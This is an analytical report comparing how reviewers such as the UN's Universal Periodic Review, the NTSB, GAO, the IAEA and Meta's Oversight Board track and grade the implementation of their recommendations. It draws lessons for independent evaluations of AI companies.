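Some of the connections UPR Info drew between recommendations and reforms are weak. Indonesia had recommended that Finland continue its efforts to eliminate discrimination and prevent violence against women and children. UPR Info credited this recommendation with a reform of Finnish equality law that extended protection to transgender and intersex people. Indonesia had not asked for that, and a request to continue existing efforts suggests that Finland was already working on discrimination.

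Governments may also have planned an action before the review recommended it. Sierra Leone ratified two conventions on child labour in June 2011, one month after Slovenia had recommended it, but a government that can ratify two treaties within a month may well have started before the review. Haiti declined a recommendation to create a human rights institution that met international standards, explaining that it was already considering whether to expand its ombudsman's office or set up a new body. Two years later the ombudsman's office had received the top international rating. UPR Info counted this as a noted recommendation that Haiti had implemented, but Haiti's explanation suggests that it might have done the same without the review.

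China's case is harder to interpret. In 2009 it did not accept recommendations to reduce the number of crimes punishable by death, but in 2011 it removed 13 economic crimes from the list, leaving 55. China may have responded to the pressure without wanting to admit it, or it may have acted for other reasons.

Lane criticises UPR Info's claim of direct results for this reason. He suggests checking whether a country's ministers, members of parliament and judges use the recommendations in their decisions. An official document that cites a recommendation as the reason for a reform is better evidence than a reform that merely came later, although a government may cite a recommendation to win support for something it had already planned.

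Neither UPR Info nor the Universal Rights Group compared the problems these recommendations addressed with similar problems that reviewers had not raised, so their studies cannot show how many of the reforms they counted would have happened anyway.

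## Reviewers that decide for themselves when a recommendation is closed

The Universal Periodic Review lets governments classify their own progress. With other reviewers, the organisation under review can argue that it has finished, but the recommendation stays open until the reviewer agrees. The reviewer may still agree without verifying that the work was done.

### Bribery reviews between governments

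Countries that join the Anti-Bribery Convention of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, must make it a crime to bribe foreign officials. They check one another through a Working Group on Bribery, which reviews each member in phases. According to the encyclopedia article *OECD Anti-Bribery Convention*, Phase 1 examines a country's laws, Phase 2 how effectively it applies them, and Phase 3 how well it enforces the convention. According to the OECD, Phase 4, which began in 2016, concentrates on enforcement results and on whatever the country left undone after Phase 3. The Working Group can therefore carry an unfinished recommendation over from one phase to the next.

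Two member countries lead each OECD evaluation of another member. The OECD also asks businesses and civil society for written evidence, so the examiners need not rely on the government alone. The working group adopts its report by "consensus minus one", which means the country under review cannot block publication. By contrast, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's entire review in May 2026.

After two years the country submits a written follow-up report. The OECD's monitoring guide (2019) provides for preparatory meetings, an evaluation by the working group and publication of the result. It has separate procedures for countries that fail to implement core recommendations, and for an additional evaluation called Phase 4bis. The working group decides whether the country has implemented each recommendation fully, partly or not at all.

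An OECD report on Australia illustrates the limits of these labels. Australia had fully implemented three recommendations from Phase 2 and partly implemented several others. But of the 28 suspected cases of foreign bribery referred to the Australian authorities, 21 had ended without charges and only one had led to prosecutions. A count of implemented recommendations leaves out these outcomes, though they don't prove that Australia was lax, since some of the 21 cases may have had no merit.

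If a country keeps failing to act, the working group can ask for more frequent progress reports, write to ministers, send a delegation to meet them or issue a public statement. One OECD presentation also lists warning investors to check their dealings with the country more carefully. Another adds suspending the country's next monitoring phase, though a government that would rather not be examined might welcome that. None of these measures is a fine, and they depend on a government caring about its reputation or its investors. Later research has tried to measure how far the reviews changed enforcement.

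An examining government may go easy on a country that will later help to examine it. It may also be strict, because bribes paid by foreign companies can cost its own exporters contracts. AI companies reviewing one another would have similarly mixed motives.

### Laws on paper and results in practice

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its assessment method, set out in FATF (2013), rates each country separately on *technical compliance* (whether its laws and institutions meet the standards) and *effectiveness* (whether they produce results). Technical compliance ratings run from "compliant" to "non-compliant", and effectiveness ratings from "high" to "low".

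Suppose a country passes a law requiring banks to report suspicious payments. The country's technical compliance improves as soon as the law takes effect, but its effectiveness stays low if the banks send few useful reports or the police don't read them.

The two kinds of rating have diverged. FATF (2022) brought together evaluations made since 2013, and FATF's summary of that report credits countries with "huge progress" in technical compliance. A summary on the legal news site JD Supra says the 120 assessed countries largely treated the changes as a box-ticking exercise. In 2025 FATF reported that 69% of jurisdictions had major or structural deficiencies in prosecuting the financing of terrorism, according to Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*. That figure covers only one kind of result, so it doesn't measure the whole gap, but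 it would be hard to explain if new laws usually led to enforcement.

Between full evaluations, a country that has passed a new law can ask FATF to raise its technical rating, and assessors can decide this mainly by reading the law. Ratings for effectiveness normally wait for a later assessment of how the system works in practice. This difference is reasonable because results take time to appear and are harder to judge from a distance. But in the meantime, a country's published ratings can improve without any change in what its police and banks do.

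FATF also publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses, and being listed can make foreign banks wary of doing business with a country. A country therefore has a strong reason to satisfy the assessors, but if a new law is enough to raise some of its ratings, it may pass the law first.

The same distinction would help with the invented company and its coding agent. An evaluator could give the company a higher technical rating for its written logging policy and a low effectiveness rating because flagged commands were read only weekly, without having to decide which fact mattered more.

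### Return visits to nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends an Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) to a nuclear plant when the government requests one. The experts compare how the plant operates with the agency's safety standards and make recommendations. The plant's managers draw up plans to correct the problems, and a team usually returns about 18 months after the first visit.

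Six people spent five days following up on a 2019 review of the Ostrovets plant in Belarus. The team included experts from Armenia, Belgium, France and Ukraine and two IAEA officials, according to World Nuclear News' *International team notes improvements at Ostrovets*. They found several of the 2019 problems fully resolved and encouraged the managers to complete the rest. A team on site can inspect equipment or ask an operator to demonstrate a procedure, so it doesn't have to rely on the plant's description. This is much closer to verification than anything in the UN reviews, although the managers know the date of the visit in advance.

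The IAEA analysed 35 follow-up missions from 2012 to 2018 and found that plants had resolved, or made satisfactory progress on, over 95% of the findings. Because this figure combines finished and unfinished work, it could be that high even if most findings were still unresolved. NS Energy reported that by June 2014 the Kozloduy plant in Bulgaria had resolved, or made satisfactory progress on, every recommendation and suggestion from 2012, which would count as 100% on this measure.

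The findings that remain open can be among the most serious. According to the IAEA, a follow-up mission to the Russian operator Rosenergoatom noted significant progress since 2018 but said that two findings needed more time. One concerned measures to eliminate severe injuries and deaths, and the other guidelines for managing severe accidents. A percentage of findings closed counts each of these the same as an improvement to paperwork.

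Plants may also look better because their governments choose whether to invite the agency. NS Energy describes follow-up missions as a standard part of the programme, which makes it harder for a plant to avoid a second visit after a bad first one, but plants whose governments never asked for a mission are still left out. The IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?* explains that the agency shares its database of results with nuclear organisations on request, so other plants can learn from the findings more easily than the public can.

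### The labels of the American accident investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents in other kinds of transport. It can't regulate anyone, so, like an AI evaluator, it depends on persuasion. By the end of September 2025, it had issued 15,682 recommendations to more than 2,500 recipients, and 1,143 were open, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

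Each recommendation has a label that records both whether the NTSB is still tracking it and what the NTSB thinks of the response. The NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines them. The main ones are:

| Label | When the NTSB uses it |
|---|---|
| Open – Await Response | Automatically, when it issues a recommendation |
| Open – Acceptable Response | The recipient plans to do something that would comply |
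| Open – Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, but the NTSB still hopes to persuade it |
| Closed – Acceptable Action | The recipient has completed what the NTSB asked for |
| Closed – Acceptable Alternate Action | The recipient has met the objective in another way |
| Closed – Unacceptable Action | The recipient disagrees and more discussion would not change its mind |
| Closed – Reconsidered | The recipient has convinced the NTSB that it should not have to act |
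| Closed – No Longer Applicable | Events have made the recommendation pointless |
| Closed – Superseded | A newer recommendation includes the important parts of the old one |

There are further labels for action that exceeds the recommendation and for recipients that never reply.

The second half of the label is essential because a reader who sees only "closed" could easily assume that the recommendation was carried out. In July 2019 the NTSB (2019) announced that it had closed eight recommendations from its list of priorities. In six cases, the recipients had done what it wanted, done more, or taken an acceptable alternative. In the seventh, the recipient's action was unacceptable, and in the eighth, a newer recommendation had replaced the old one.

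The NTSB can admit a mistake by classifying a recommendation as "Reconsidered". It does this when the recipient shows that the proposed change would not work or would create other problems. It also uses the category when the recipient was already complying before the NTSB made the recommendation, so that it doesn't take credit for the change. UPR Info had no such category for cases like Haiti's human rights institution.

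These labels would make OpenAI's three public refusals in the gpt-oss review easier to interpret. A reviewer could mark a recommendation "reconsidered" if it found OpenAI's reasons convincing, or mark the response "unacceptable" and say why if it didn't. At present readers know that OpenAI declined, but not whether the reviewers changed their minds.

### How the NTSB checks a claim

Recipients write to the NTSB about what they have done or plan to do. Its staff evaluate the letters and draft replies, and Board members approve the classification. In 2025 the staff analysed 132 responses, held 62 meetings about recommendations, and followed up 138 times by email or phone, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The office responsible has about 29 positions, including some for press relations, congressional relations and video production. Tracking over a thousand recommendations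 by letter therefore takes fairly few staff.

The NTSB judges for itself whether the responses to its recommendations are adequate. Its annual report explains why it closed seven recommendations to the Department of Transportation's agencies and the Coast Guard as unacceptable in 2025. In several of these cases, the agency had said it was finished.

| What the NTSB wanted | What the agency reported | Why the NTSB disagreed |
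|---|---|---|
| The Coast Guard should test its civilian staff after accidents by the standard in federal marine rules | It had updated its policies and wanted the recommendation closed | The new policies did not require alcohol tests for civilian staff |
| The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) should tell inspectors about an accident and stress its guidance on airlines undergoing major changes | It had sent all employees a broadcast about the accident | The broadcast came before the recommendation and did not stress the guidance |
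| The FAA should bring all commercial air tours under one set of national standards | It had extended a rule on safety management systems | The rule did not replace national standards or remove the existing exception |

If these agencies had classified their own responses, they could have recorded all three recommendations as implemented. The NTSB found the differences between what it had recommended and what the agencies did by comparing its original wording with a policy, a broadcast and a regulation. An outside reviewer could compare its own recommendations with an AI company's published safety framework in the same way.

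What people do is harder to check from documents. In September 2022 a seaplane crashed in Washington state, killing all ten people on board, after part of its tail control came apart because a lock ring was missing. The NTSB recommended clearer maintenance instructions and a warning about unapproved seals. According to its *Safety Recommendations*, it closed three recommendations to the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, in April 2026, after the company had revised its manual and sent a message to operators. These changes deal directly with the cause of the crash, but the NTSB can't tell from the manual whether every mechanic now fits a new ring.

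The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial chemical accidents, uses similar labels and partly addresses this problem. According to its *Recommendation Statuses*, the CSB periodically surveys recipients of major closed recommendations to find out whether they still comply. A survey is weaker than a visit because it relies on the recipient's honesty, but it can still detect safety measures that an organisation adopted and later dropped, which most reviewers never look for.

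A recipient that refuses for long enough will get its recommendation closed. The NTSB tracked the Coast Guard recommendation for about 13 years, starting in 2012, before closing it. Closure ended the correspondence, but the word "unacceptable" stayed on the public record, which is more informative than the UN's "discontinued".

### What the 82% acceptance rate means

The NTSB used to publish an annual acceptance rate. In its *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009), the rate rises from 80.5% in 1988 to 82.2% in 2008 and stays between 80.5% and 82.5% throughout. A rate this steady is almost certainly cumulative, covering all recommendations since the NTSB began in 1967, so one bad year would barely have changed it.

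A recommendation can be accepted without being implemented. A news report, AIN's *NTSB* (2007), said that recipients had implemented 82% of more than 12,100 NTSB recommendations, while 989 were still open. That is about 9,900 recommendations if the rate covers all of them, but about 9,100, or 75% of all those issued, if it covers only closed ones. The rate could also count open recommendations with an acceptable response, in which case some of the changes it counts were only planned.

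More recent figures have problems too. The annual report for 2025 gives 113 acceptable closures and 12 unacceptable ones, while the NTSB's web page on safety recommendations gives 67 and nine for the same year. The acceptable share is similar, at 90% and 88%, but the number of acceptable closures differs by 46, possibly because the two sources count recipients differently. The web page counts each new recommendation once, however many organisations receive it, but counts closures separately for each recipient, so dividing its closures by its new recommendations would give a meaningless rate.

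The rate also differs greatly between recipients. In 2025 the NTSB closed nine recommendations to the FAA as acceptable and six as unacceptable, which is 60% acceptable, but 15 cases are too few to show a trend. *Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, counted 1,396 aviation recommendations to the FAA since 2000 and found that the NTSB had closed nearly 25% as unacceptable or superseded. The FAA also had 187 open recommendations. If nearly all of those date from the same period, roughly 62% of the 1,396 had closed in some other way, most of them presumably as acceptable.

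The journalists' 25% probably overstates how often the FAA refused, because it includes superseded recommendations, which the NTSB may have replaced with better versions after an acceptable response. Still, the FAA's record looks weaker than the 82% for all recipients, perhaps partly because of what the NTSB asks of it. Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, told the journalists that the agency must weigh the costs and benefits of a proposed rule, whereas the NTSB can recommend whatever it thinks would improve safety. The word "cost" appeared in the correspondence on 90 aviation recommendations for which the NTSB called the FAA's responses unacceptable.

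One of the disputed recommendations, from 2016, would require flight data recorders and monitoring on all commuter and charter flights. The NTSB has repeated it five times. Featherston and colleagues counted at least 19 deaths in the later accidents that led it to do so, including those in the 2020 helicopter crash that killed the basketball player Kobe Bryant. Recorders might not have prevented those deaths, because they mainly help investigators and safety managers find problems, which operators must then correct.

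Public letters let readers follow such disputes. According to The Air Current, the FAA at first agreed that systems showing pilots the position of nearby aircraft "contribute to aviation safety", but it preferred voluntary adoption. In 2022 the NTSB told the FAA that this was not enough. The FAA took almost a year and a half to answer that its existing requirements were adequate. The exchange shows that the FAA changed its argument from how to act to whether it needed to act at all, which a single status label would not reveal.

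Journalists' counts need the same care as official ones. Trains' *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) reported that the US railroad regulator had acted on only five of 81 NTSB recommendations, or 6%. But if most of the 81 were recommendations that had stayed open, a low figure would be almost inevitable, because those the regulator had acted on would already have left the list.

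### Three similar figures from the Government Accountability Office

GAO also decides for itself when to close a recommendation, even if the agency says it has finished. An agency need only meet a recommendation's intent, so GAO's auditors have some discretion, as the NTSB does with its "alternate action" label. GAO uses the label "Closed-implemented" whether an auditor tested a new system or only read the policy that created it.

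By January 2026, agencies had implemented 77% of the recommendations issued five years earlier, according to Legis1. GAO has elsewhere given a slightly lower figure of about 75% over four years. Two other GAO figures are similar but measure different things.

| Result | Recommendations covered | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| 77% by January 2026 | Those issued to federal agencies five years earlier | Implemented |
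| 77% by March 2026 | 2,148 made since 2011 to agencies and Congress about overlap, duplication and savings | Fully or partly addressed |
| Just over 75% by April 2026 | More than 1,150 made to Congress since 2000 | No longer unresolved |

The second figure comes from GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan*, which reports 1,538 items fully addressed and 124 partly addressed. Counting only the fully addressed items lowers the rate to 72%. The third comes from FEDmanager's *GAO*, which reported that nearly a quarter of the recommendations to Congress remained unresolved. The third rate might count as resolved some recommendations that Congress never carried out, because an item can also be resolved when it no longer applies.

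The five-year rate has the soundest design, because every recommendation in it has had about the same amount of time to be carried out. But the results come late: GAO reported making 1,833 new recommendations in fiscal year 2025, and a five-year rate won't include them until about 2030. An evaluator of AI companies could use the same design with a much shorter window, such as 90 days, and add a second check after a year.

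The government-wide rate is a poor guide to any particular agency or problem. Legis1 reported that NASA had 46 open recommendations and had made no progress in a year on four that GAO considered priorities, including one on cost transparency in its Moon programme.

Letting the reviewer, rather than the reviewed organisation, decide when a recommendation is closed doesn't remove every motive to inflate the implementation rate. GAO is independent of the agencies it reviews, but an audit office that justifies its budget partly by its results has a reason to count generously and to recommend things that agencies will do. In November 2026 GAO reported $62.5 billion in financial benefits for the fiscal year, and it has told Congress that raising the share of recommendations implemented by ten percentage points could add billions of dollars in a typical year.

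### Whether the rates can be compared

The nuclear missions have the highest published figure, at more than 95%, followed by the NTSB at 82% and GAO at 77%. The three figures measure different things after different periods, so they don't show that on-site inspection works best.

| Reviewer | Total | Time allowed | Does unfinished work count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Findings at 35 return missions | Usually 18 months | Yes, if progress is satisfactory |
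| NTSB | Apparently all recommendations since 1967, possibly without open ones | From no time to several decades | Possibly |
| GAO | One year's recommendations to agencies | Five years | No |

GAO's rate would be higher if it counted satisfactory progress as success, and the IAEA's would be lower, perhaps much lower, if it counted only resolved findings.

The recommendations also differ in difficulty. A nuclear plant that receives a safety mission can often correct a written procedure on its own authority. The FAA may need years to make a rule that thousands of operators must follow, and an agency responding to a GAO recommendation may need money from Congress. Even if the reviewers all defined "closed" the same way, we would expect the plant to finish first.

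The NTSB's acceptance rate leaves out some of the easiest changes. Investigators often discuss a danger with a company during an investigation, and the company fixes it without a formal recommendation. The NTSB counted 356 such "safety actions" in 2025, compared with 131 new recommendations. After a streetcar derailment near Boston, for example, the transit authority began installing cameras that would have helped explain the driver's mistake. The formal recommendations are probably harder to carry out on average, so the acceptance rate may understate the NTSB's influence.

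Recommendations from the same accident can fare very differently depending on their urgency and scope. After a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations in March, and the Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately. The final report contained 50 more. Six months after adopting them, the NTSB wrote that the country was "no closer" to addressing many of the safety gaps, although it credited Congress with significant steps. Neither response is a fair measure of how the government generally responds to accident investigators.

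### Raising the rate without raising safety

A reviewer can raise its implementation rate by recommending only what a company is likely to accept. Suppose an evaluator makes ten recommendations to an AI company, which carries out six and refuses four because they would delay its next model, for a rate of 60%. The next year, the evaluator expects similar refusals, so it leaves out such requests and makes only six recommendations. The company carries out all six, and the rate rises to 100%. The company has done the same amount of work, but the second year's record no longer shows what it would refuse to do.

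The evaluator in this example could be honest and still want to keep its access to the company, or reasonably prefer getting six changes made to arguing about ten. Reviewers have good reason to make recommendations practical, since advice that nobody could follow is useless. The NTSB's staff try to write recommendations that are "actionable, effective, and measurable". The risk is that reviewers give up effectiveness to make recommendations more actionable and measurable. OpenAI's limit of 14 business days on the gpt-oss recommendations ruled out slower changes before the review had started.

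Negotiating the wording of a recommendation or splitting it into several can have the same effect. If the evaluator of the invented coding agent records only the negotiated wording, the company may reach full implementation with a much weaker safeguard. An evaluator who divides one easy change into five recommendations, and leaves one difficult change whole, can report that five out of six were implemented when the company has made only the easy change.

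Some negotiation improves safety, because the company knows its own systems and may see a better solution. The NTSB's label for alternate action allows for this, and its dispute with the Coast Guard shows that it doesn't accept every alternative. The original wording needs to stay public next to the outcome so that readers can judge whether the company found a better way to meet the objective or the reviewer gave up part of it.

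Even an honest rate based on demanding recommendations measures only whether action was taken, and that action may not be enough. After a commuter train caught fire near Philadelphia in February 2025, its operator, SEPTA, took steps to reduce the risk. Trains of the same type have since caught fire four more times, twice after SEPTA's first efforts. The NTSB was still watching for fires, so it was able to respond with three urgent recommendations in September. A reviewer that checked only whether SEPTA had taken the promised steps might already have closed the file.

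## Self-grading compared with independent grading

The NTSB's annual report describes agencies that thought they had finished when the NTSB disagreed, but it selects cases that ended badly. Measuring how often organisations overrate themselves requires records in which both sides graded the same recommendations, including those they agreed on. OpenAI and METR produced a small record of this kind for gpt-oss, in which OpenAI counted nine of 17 recommendations as carried out and METR counted eight. The social media company Meta and its Oversight Board have produced a much larger one, covering more than 300 recommendations since 2021.

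Meta created the Board in 2020 to review its decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it only has to respond publicly, within 60 days, to the Board's recommendations for wider changes. Most of these recommendations concern content rules rather than AI safety, but the Board is in much the same position as an AI evaluator because Meta holds most of the evidence and funds the Board. In 2024, Meta added $30 million to a trust for the Board, set up so that Meta cannot take the money back.

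### Two sets of labels

Meta gives each recommendation one label for what it has agreed to do and another for its progress. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* defines the first kind of label.

| Meta's label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Implementing fully | Meta agrees, and has implemented the recommendation in full or will do so |
| Implementing in part | Meta agrees with the overall aim, and has done related work or will do so |
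| Assessing feasibility | Meta has not decided |
| Work Meta already does | Something Meta already does addresses the recommendation |
| No further action | Meta will not implement the recommendation |

"Implementing fully" therefore covers both finished work and plans. The second label is "complete", "in progress" or "no further updates", and "complete" means that Meta has done what it promised in its response. If Meta agrees to a third of a recommendation and does that third, the recommendation is labelled "complete". Meta refused to publish its list of "dangerous" people and organisations, and Meta's table lists that recommendation as both "no further action" and "complete", so a count of completed recommendations would include a refusal.

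In its first year the Board recorded only whether Meta said it would agree to a recommendation. *Burden of Proof* (Shiffman, Miller and colleagues) explains that the Board could not judge whether Meta had misread a request or how much of it Meta had carried out. In July 2021 the Board set up a committee to track implementation, and it hired a team to collect evidence.

The Oversight Board now grades Meta's reply to a recommendation separately from Meta's action on it. According to the Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*, a reply is "comprehensive" if Meta addresses every part of the recommendation, gives a concrete timeline and commits to action. It is "somewhat comprehensive" if Meta does two of the three. The Board's categories for the action depend on what Meta has published. The counts below, as of 18 August 2025, come from the Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

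| Board's category | Recommendations | Share of 317 |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation demonstrated through published information | 60 | 19% |
| Partial implementation demonstrated through published information | 47 | 15% |
| Progress reported | 89 | 28% |
| Meta reported implementation, or work it already does, without publishing proof | 47 | 15% |
| Declined after a feasibility assessment | 12 | 4% |
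| Declined | 34 | 11% |
| Omitted or reframed | 26 | 8% |

The table covers 315 of the 317 recommendations. Meta had probably not yet answered the other two.

### The latest totals

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company had committed to implementing, or was exploring the feasibility of, 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. Exploring feasibility is weak progress, and the Board lists 12 recommendations that Meta explored and then declined.

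The Board's own headline figure of 74%, which appears to agree closely with Meta's grading, covers recommendations that Meta had implemented, was working on or described as work it already did. The co-chairs wrote in the same report that their method requires proof from Meta, but the figure includes claims for which Meta had published none. The matching categories in the table also add up to 77%, and the report doesn't explain the difference. If only published proof counts, the rate is 19% for full implementation and 34% when partial implementation is included.

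Leaving out refusals and unfinished work gives a more useful figure for judging self-classification. Meta had either reported completing 154 recommendations or shown that it had at least partly implemented them, and the Board had no published proof for 47 of these, or 31%. In December 2023 the corresponding share was 41%, based on percentages from Shiffman and colleagues. The fall suggests that Meta had become better at supplying evidence, or that the Board had begun asking for things that were easier to prove.

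The 31% isn't an error rate, because some of the 47 unproven claims may be true, and Meta may have considered some of the recommendations with proof of partial implementation to be fully implemented.

### Thirty-six recommendations with both grades

The Oversight Board's tracker of 24 January 2023 shows Meta's label next to the Board's assessment. The first 36 entries, from cases in the first half of 2021, compare as follows.

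| Meta's label | Fully shown | Partly shown | Progress reported | No published proof | Declined or omitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementing or implemented fully | 4 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| Implementing or implemented in part | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Work Meta already does | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Assessing feasibility | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| No further action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

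The Board found proof of full implementation for four of the 12 recommendations in Meta's top category, and for none of the eight that Meta described as existing work. Meta and the Board agreed on which three recommendations Meta had refused. By the Board's standard of proof, Meta's classifications were therefore least reliable when they were most favourable to the company.

The second row is more surprising because the Board graded five recommendations higher than Meta did. One reason may be that Meta used "in part" in two ways. Facebook (2021), as the company was then called, explained that the term could mean it had done only a portion of what the Board recommended or was following the Board's guidance by a different method. The Board could reasonably count a different method as full implementation if it worked.

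These early recommendations date from before the Board began stating what would count as proof, so the proportions may not hold for later ones. But they do show that comparing totals can hide errors, because a company that overrates six recommendations and underrates five will report nearly the right total despite being wrong about 11.

### A recommendation that Meta calls complete and the Board calls declined

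In October 2020 an automated system removed a Brazilian user's Instagram post about the symptoms of breast cancer. The Board overturned the removal in January 2021. Among other things, it recommended that users be able to appeal to a human reviewer when an automated system removes a post for nudity.

Meta answered in February 2021 that it was assessing whether this was feasible. Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity* says that content reviewers already handled most appeals, and would handle any appeal about nudity except where the pandemic had left too few staff. It also defends using automation to recheck decisions.

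By January 2023, Meta had labeled the recommendation "implemented fully", while the Oversight Board had labeled it "declined after feasibility assessment". The Board's *Breast Self-Exam* (2024) repeated that Meta had declined it. In June 2026, Meta's table still listed it as "implementing fully" and "complete".

The two sides probably read the request differently. Meta can say that users can appeal and that people review most appeals, whereas the Board seems to want human review for everyone who asks. In the full text of its recommendation, the Board also told Meta to stop relying on its nudity rules to catch sexual exploitation, but the shorter version in Meta's table omits this. UPR Info's averaging rule would turn "fully implemented" and "declined" into "partly implemented", which is neither side's view.

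Knowing what share of eligible appeals a person actually reviewed could settle much of this. The Board asked Meta for that figure in connection with a related recommendation about restoring human review after the pandemic. Shiffman and colleagues list it among the requests Meta had not yet met.

For another recommendation from the same case, the Board rated Meta's progress higher than Meta did. The Board had asked Meta to improve its automated detection so that it would stop wrongly flagging posts about breast cancer. A later Oversight Board tracker lists the recommendation as implemented, based on published information, but Meta's table still lists it as "in progress". Meta's version of the recommendation includes better reporting on automated enforcement, so Meta may be tracking a larger task than the Board is.

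Meta's first response to the breast cancer case dealt with six recommendations, while the Board counts nine. The two records also number them differently, with the Board's second recommendation appearing as Meta's third, so anyone comparing them has to match items by their wording.

### Why the grades differ

Some early disagreements came from misreadings. The Board recommended a report on how Meta had enforced all its rules during the pandemic, and Meta replied that it would look for ways to share how well it was combating COVID-19 misinformation. According to Shiffman and colleagues, the Board and Meta had communicated only in writing, and the recommendation combined several requests without stating what would count as success. A conversation later cleared up the misunderstanding. The Board now tries to ask for one change at a time and often states when it will consider a recommendation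 implemented.

Meta's labels give it credit for plans. In January 2021 the Board asked Meta to make clear that Facebook's rules take precedence when they conflict with Instagram's. Meta labelled this "implementing fully" but had still not finished almost three years later. According to the Board's annual report, Meta has since unified its policies across Facebook, Instagram and Threads, so the plan seems to have been genuine. But during those three years, a reader who took "implementing fully" to mean "implemented" would have been wrong.

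Meta has also claimed credit for earlier work. In November 2021, it moved eight recommendations into the category "work Meta already does" and stopped giving updates on them (Meta, 2021). One asked the company to review openly whether it had contributed to the false story of electoral fraud that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The Board classifies this recommendation as one for which Meta published nothing to demonstrate implementation. When a recommendation asks for a public account, the company should be able to point to one. The NTSB's "Reconsidered" label also covers earlier work, but the recipient has to convince the NTSB.

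Meta sometimes replaces a difficult request with an easier one. After it removed a picture of Indigenous art as hate speech, the Board asked it to measure how accurately moderators applied the exceptions for artistic expression and for posts about human rights violations. Meta answered that it had no ready sample of such posts and that experts would have to label each one by hand. Thirteen months after the recommendation, it gave the Board a figure for the overall precision of its hate speech enforcement, which it called consistently very high. Shiffman and colleagues point out that this figure doesn't show how accurately moderators treat artistic expression. Overall precision can be high even if moderators make many mistakes about a small group's posts.

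The Board's newer tests make this kind of substitution easier to see. Meta marked the following three recommendations as complete in its update for the second half of 2025. Two concern the Meta Content Library, which replaced CrowdTangle, an earlier tool for studying public posts.

| What the Board recommended | The Board's test | What Meta reported |
|---|---|---|
| Admit former CrowdTangle users to the library within three weeks of applying | A list of former users and their waiting times, with at least 75% within three weeks | A new application portal and a refusal to share the list, on privacy grounds |
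| Make the library at least as useful as CrowdTangle | A survey in which at least 75% of users say they can reasonably do their research | User feedback, added features and a public log of changes |
| Report governments' requests to review health misinformation | A separate section in Meta's report on enforcing its rules | Other reports on content restrictions, with case studies |

Meta labelled all three recommendations "implementing in part", so it did not claim to have carried them out in full. Privacy is a fair reason to withhold researchers' names, but Meta could have published the waiting times without them. Its update does not show that any of the three tests was met, and a reader who saw only the label "complete" would not know that.

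In other cases Meta and the Board may agree about what Meta should do, but the Board lacks evidence that Meta has done it. Evidence is easiest to get when the change is public. Shiffman and colleagues report that 51% of the recommendations with proof of full or partial implementation concerned the wording of Meta's rules, and 29% concerned how Meta enforced them. Enforcement changes take longer, and proving them usually requires internal data.

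The most serious possible cause of a disagreement between the two grades is a false statement by the developer. Identifying one requires internal records, interviews or a test of the product, so comparing labels isn't enough.

### Unproven claims that may be true

Protesters in Iran use a slogan against the country's supreme leader that literally means "death to Khamenei" but can also mean "down with Khamenei". The Board told Meta to stop treating the slogan as a threat when people used it about the protests, and to reverse penalties for posts it had wrongly removed. Meta said it had done this but gave no figures for restored posts or affected accounts. The Board found outside evidence for Meta's claim.

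The Board then used CrowdTangle to compare the number of posts containing the slogan before and after its decision. It found nearly 30% more afterward on Instagram and no statistically significant difference on Facebook's groups and pages. Shiffman and colleagues reasonably take the Instagram result as support for Meta's claim, but the evidence is weak. News from Iran could also have changed how often people posted the slogan, and the comparison can't show whether Meta reversed any penalties.

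Meta took about two years to publish evidence that it had improved its detection of breast cancer posts. It launched the improvements in 2021, and the Board still had no published evidence in January 2023. Meta later disclosed that over 30 days in 2023 the improved system had sent 2,500 posts to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically, and a new system for health content had sent another 1,000. The Board then raised its grade. The lower grade reflected the evidence available to the Board at the time, so Meta's behaviour need not have changed between the two grades.

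Meta could not give a total for the two years because its data retention rules had required it to delete some records. It also did not say how many breast cancer posts it had removed, so it is unclear whether 3,500 is most of the problem or a small part of it. Meta also continued to make mistakes. The Board's 2024 decision concerned a breast self-examination video that Meta had removed nine years after a user posted it and restored only when the Board asked about it.

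Workload is another innocent explanation for gaps. In November 2021 Meta said that its teams were handling between five and 35 recommendations at a time, that most needed more than a dozen people to assess, and that the 30 days it then had were too short. It had made no meaningful progress on 13 of the 23 transparency recommendations in that update, because other projects were competing for the same staff. This is Meta's own account, and Meta chooses how many people to assign. But Meta volunteered the lack of progress, which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate effort to look good.

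Self-grading can produce one-sided errors even when nobody intends to mislead. If Meta's staff always resolve doubts about wording in the company's favour, its totals will be too high. To judge how far to trust the totals, readers need to know the direction and size of the errors more than the motive.

### Mistakes by the outside grader

Some of the Board's grades are also wrong, or at least hard to defend. Under its rules, a reply is comprehensive only if Meta commits to action. Yet in its January 2023 tracker, the Board rated Meta's refusal to publish the list of dangerous organisations as comprehensive, and two other refusals as not comprehensive. The Board may have been rewarding a well-explained refusal, which would be sensible, but its published criteria don't provide for that.

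The Board may also have graded Meta too generously on translation. It recommended translating both the public rules and the internal instructions for moderators into Punjabi. Meta's summary of its translation work in November 2021 mentioned only the public rules. Meta labelled its response "in part", but the Board recorded implementation as demonstrated. Unless Meta also translated the internal instructions, Meta's own lower grade was more accurate.

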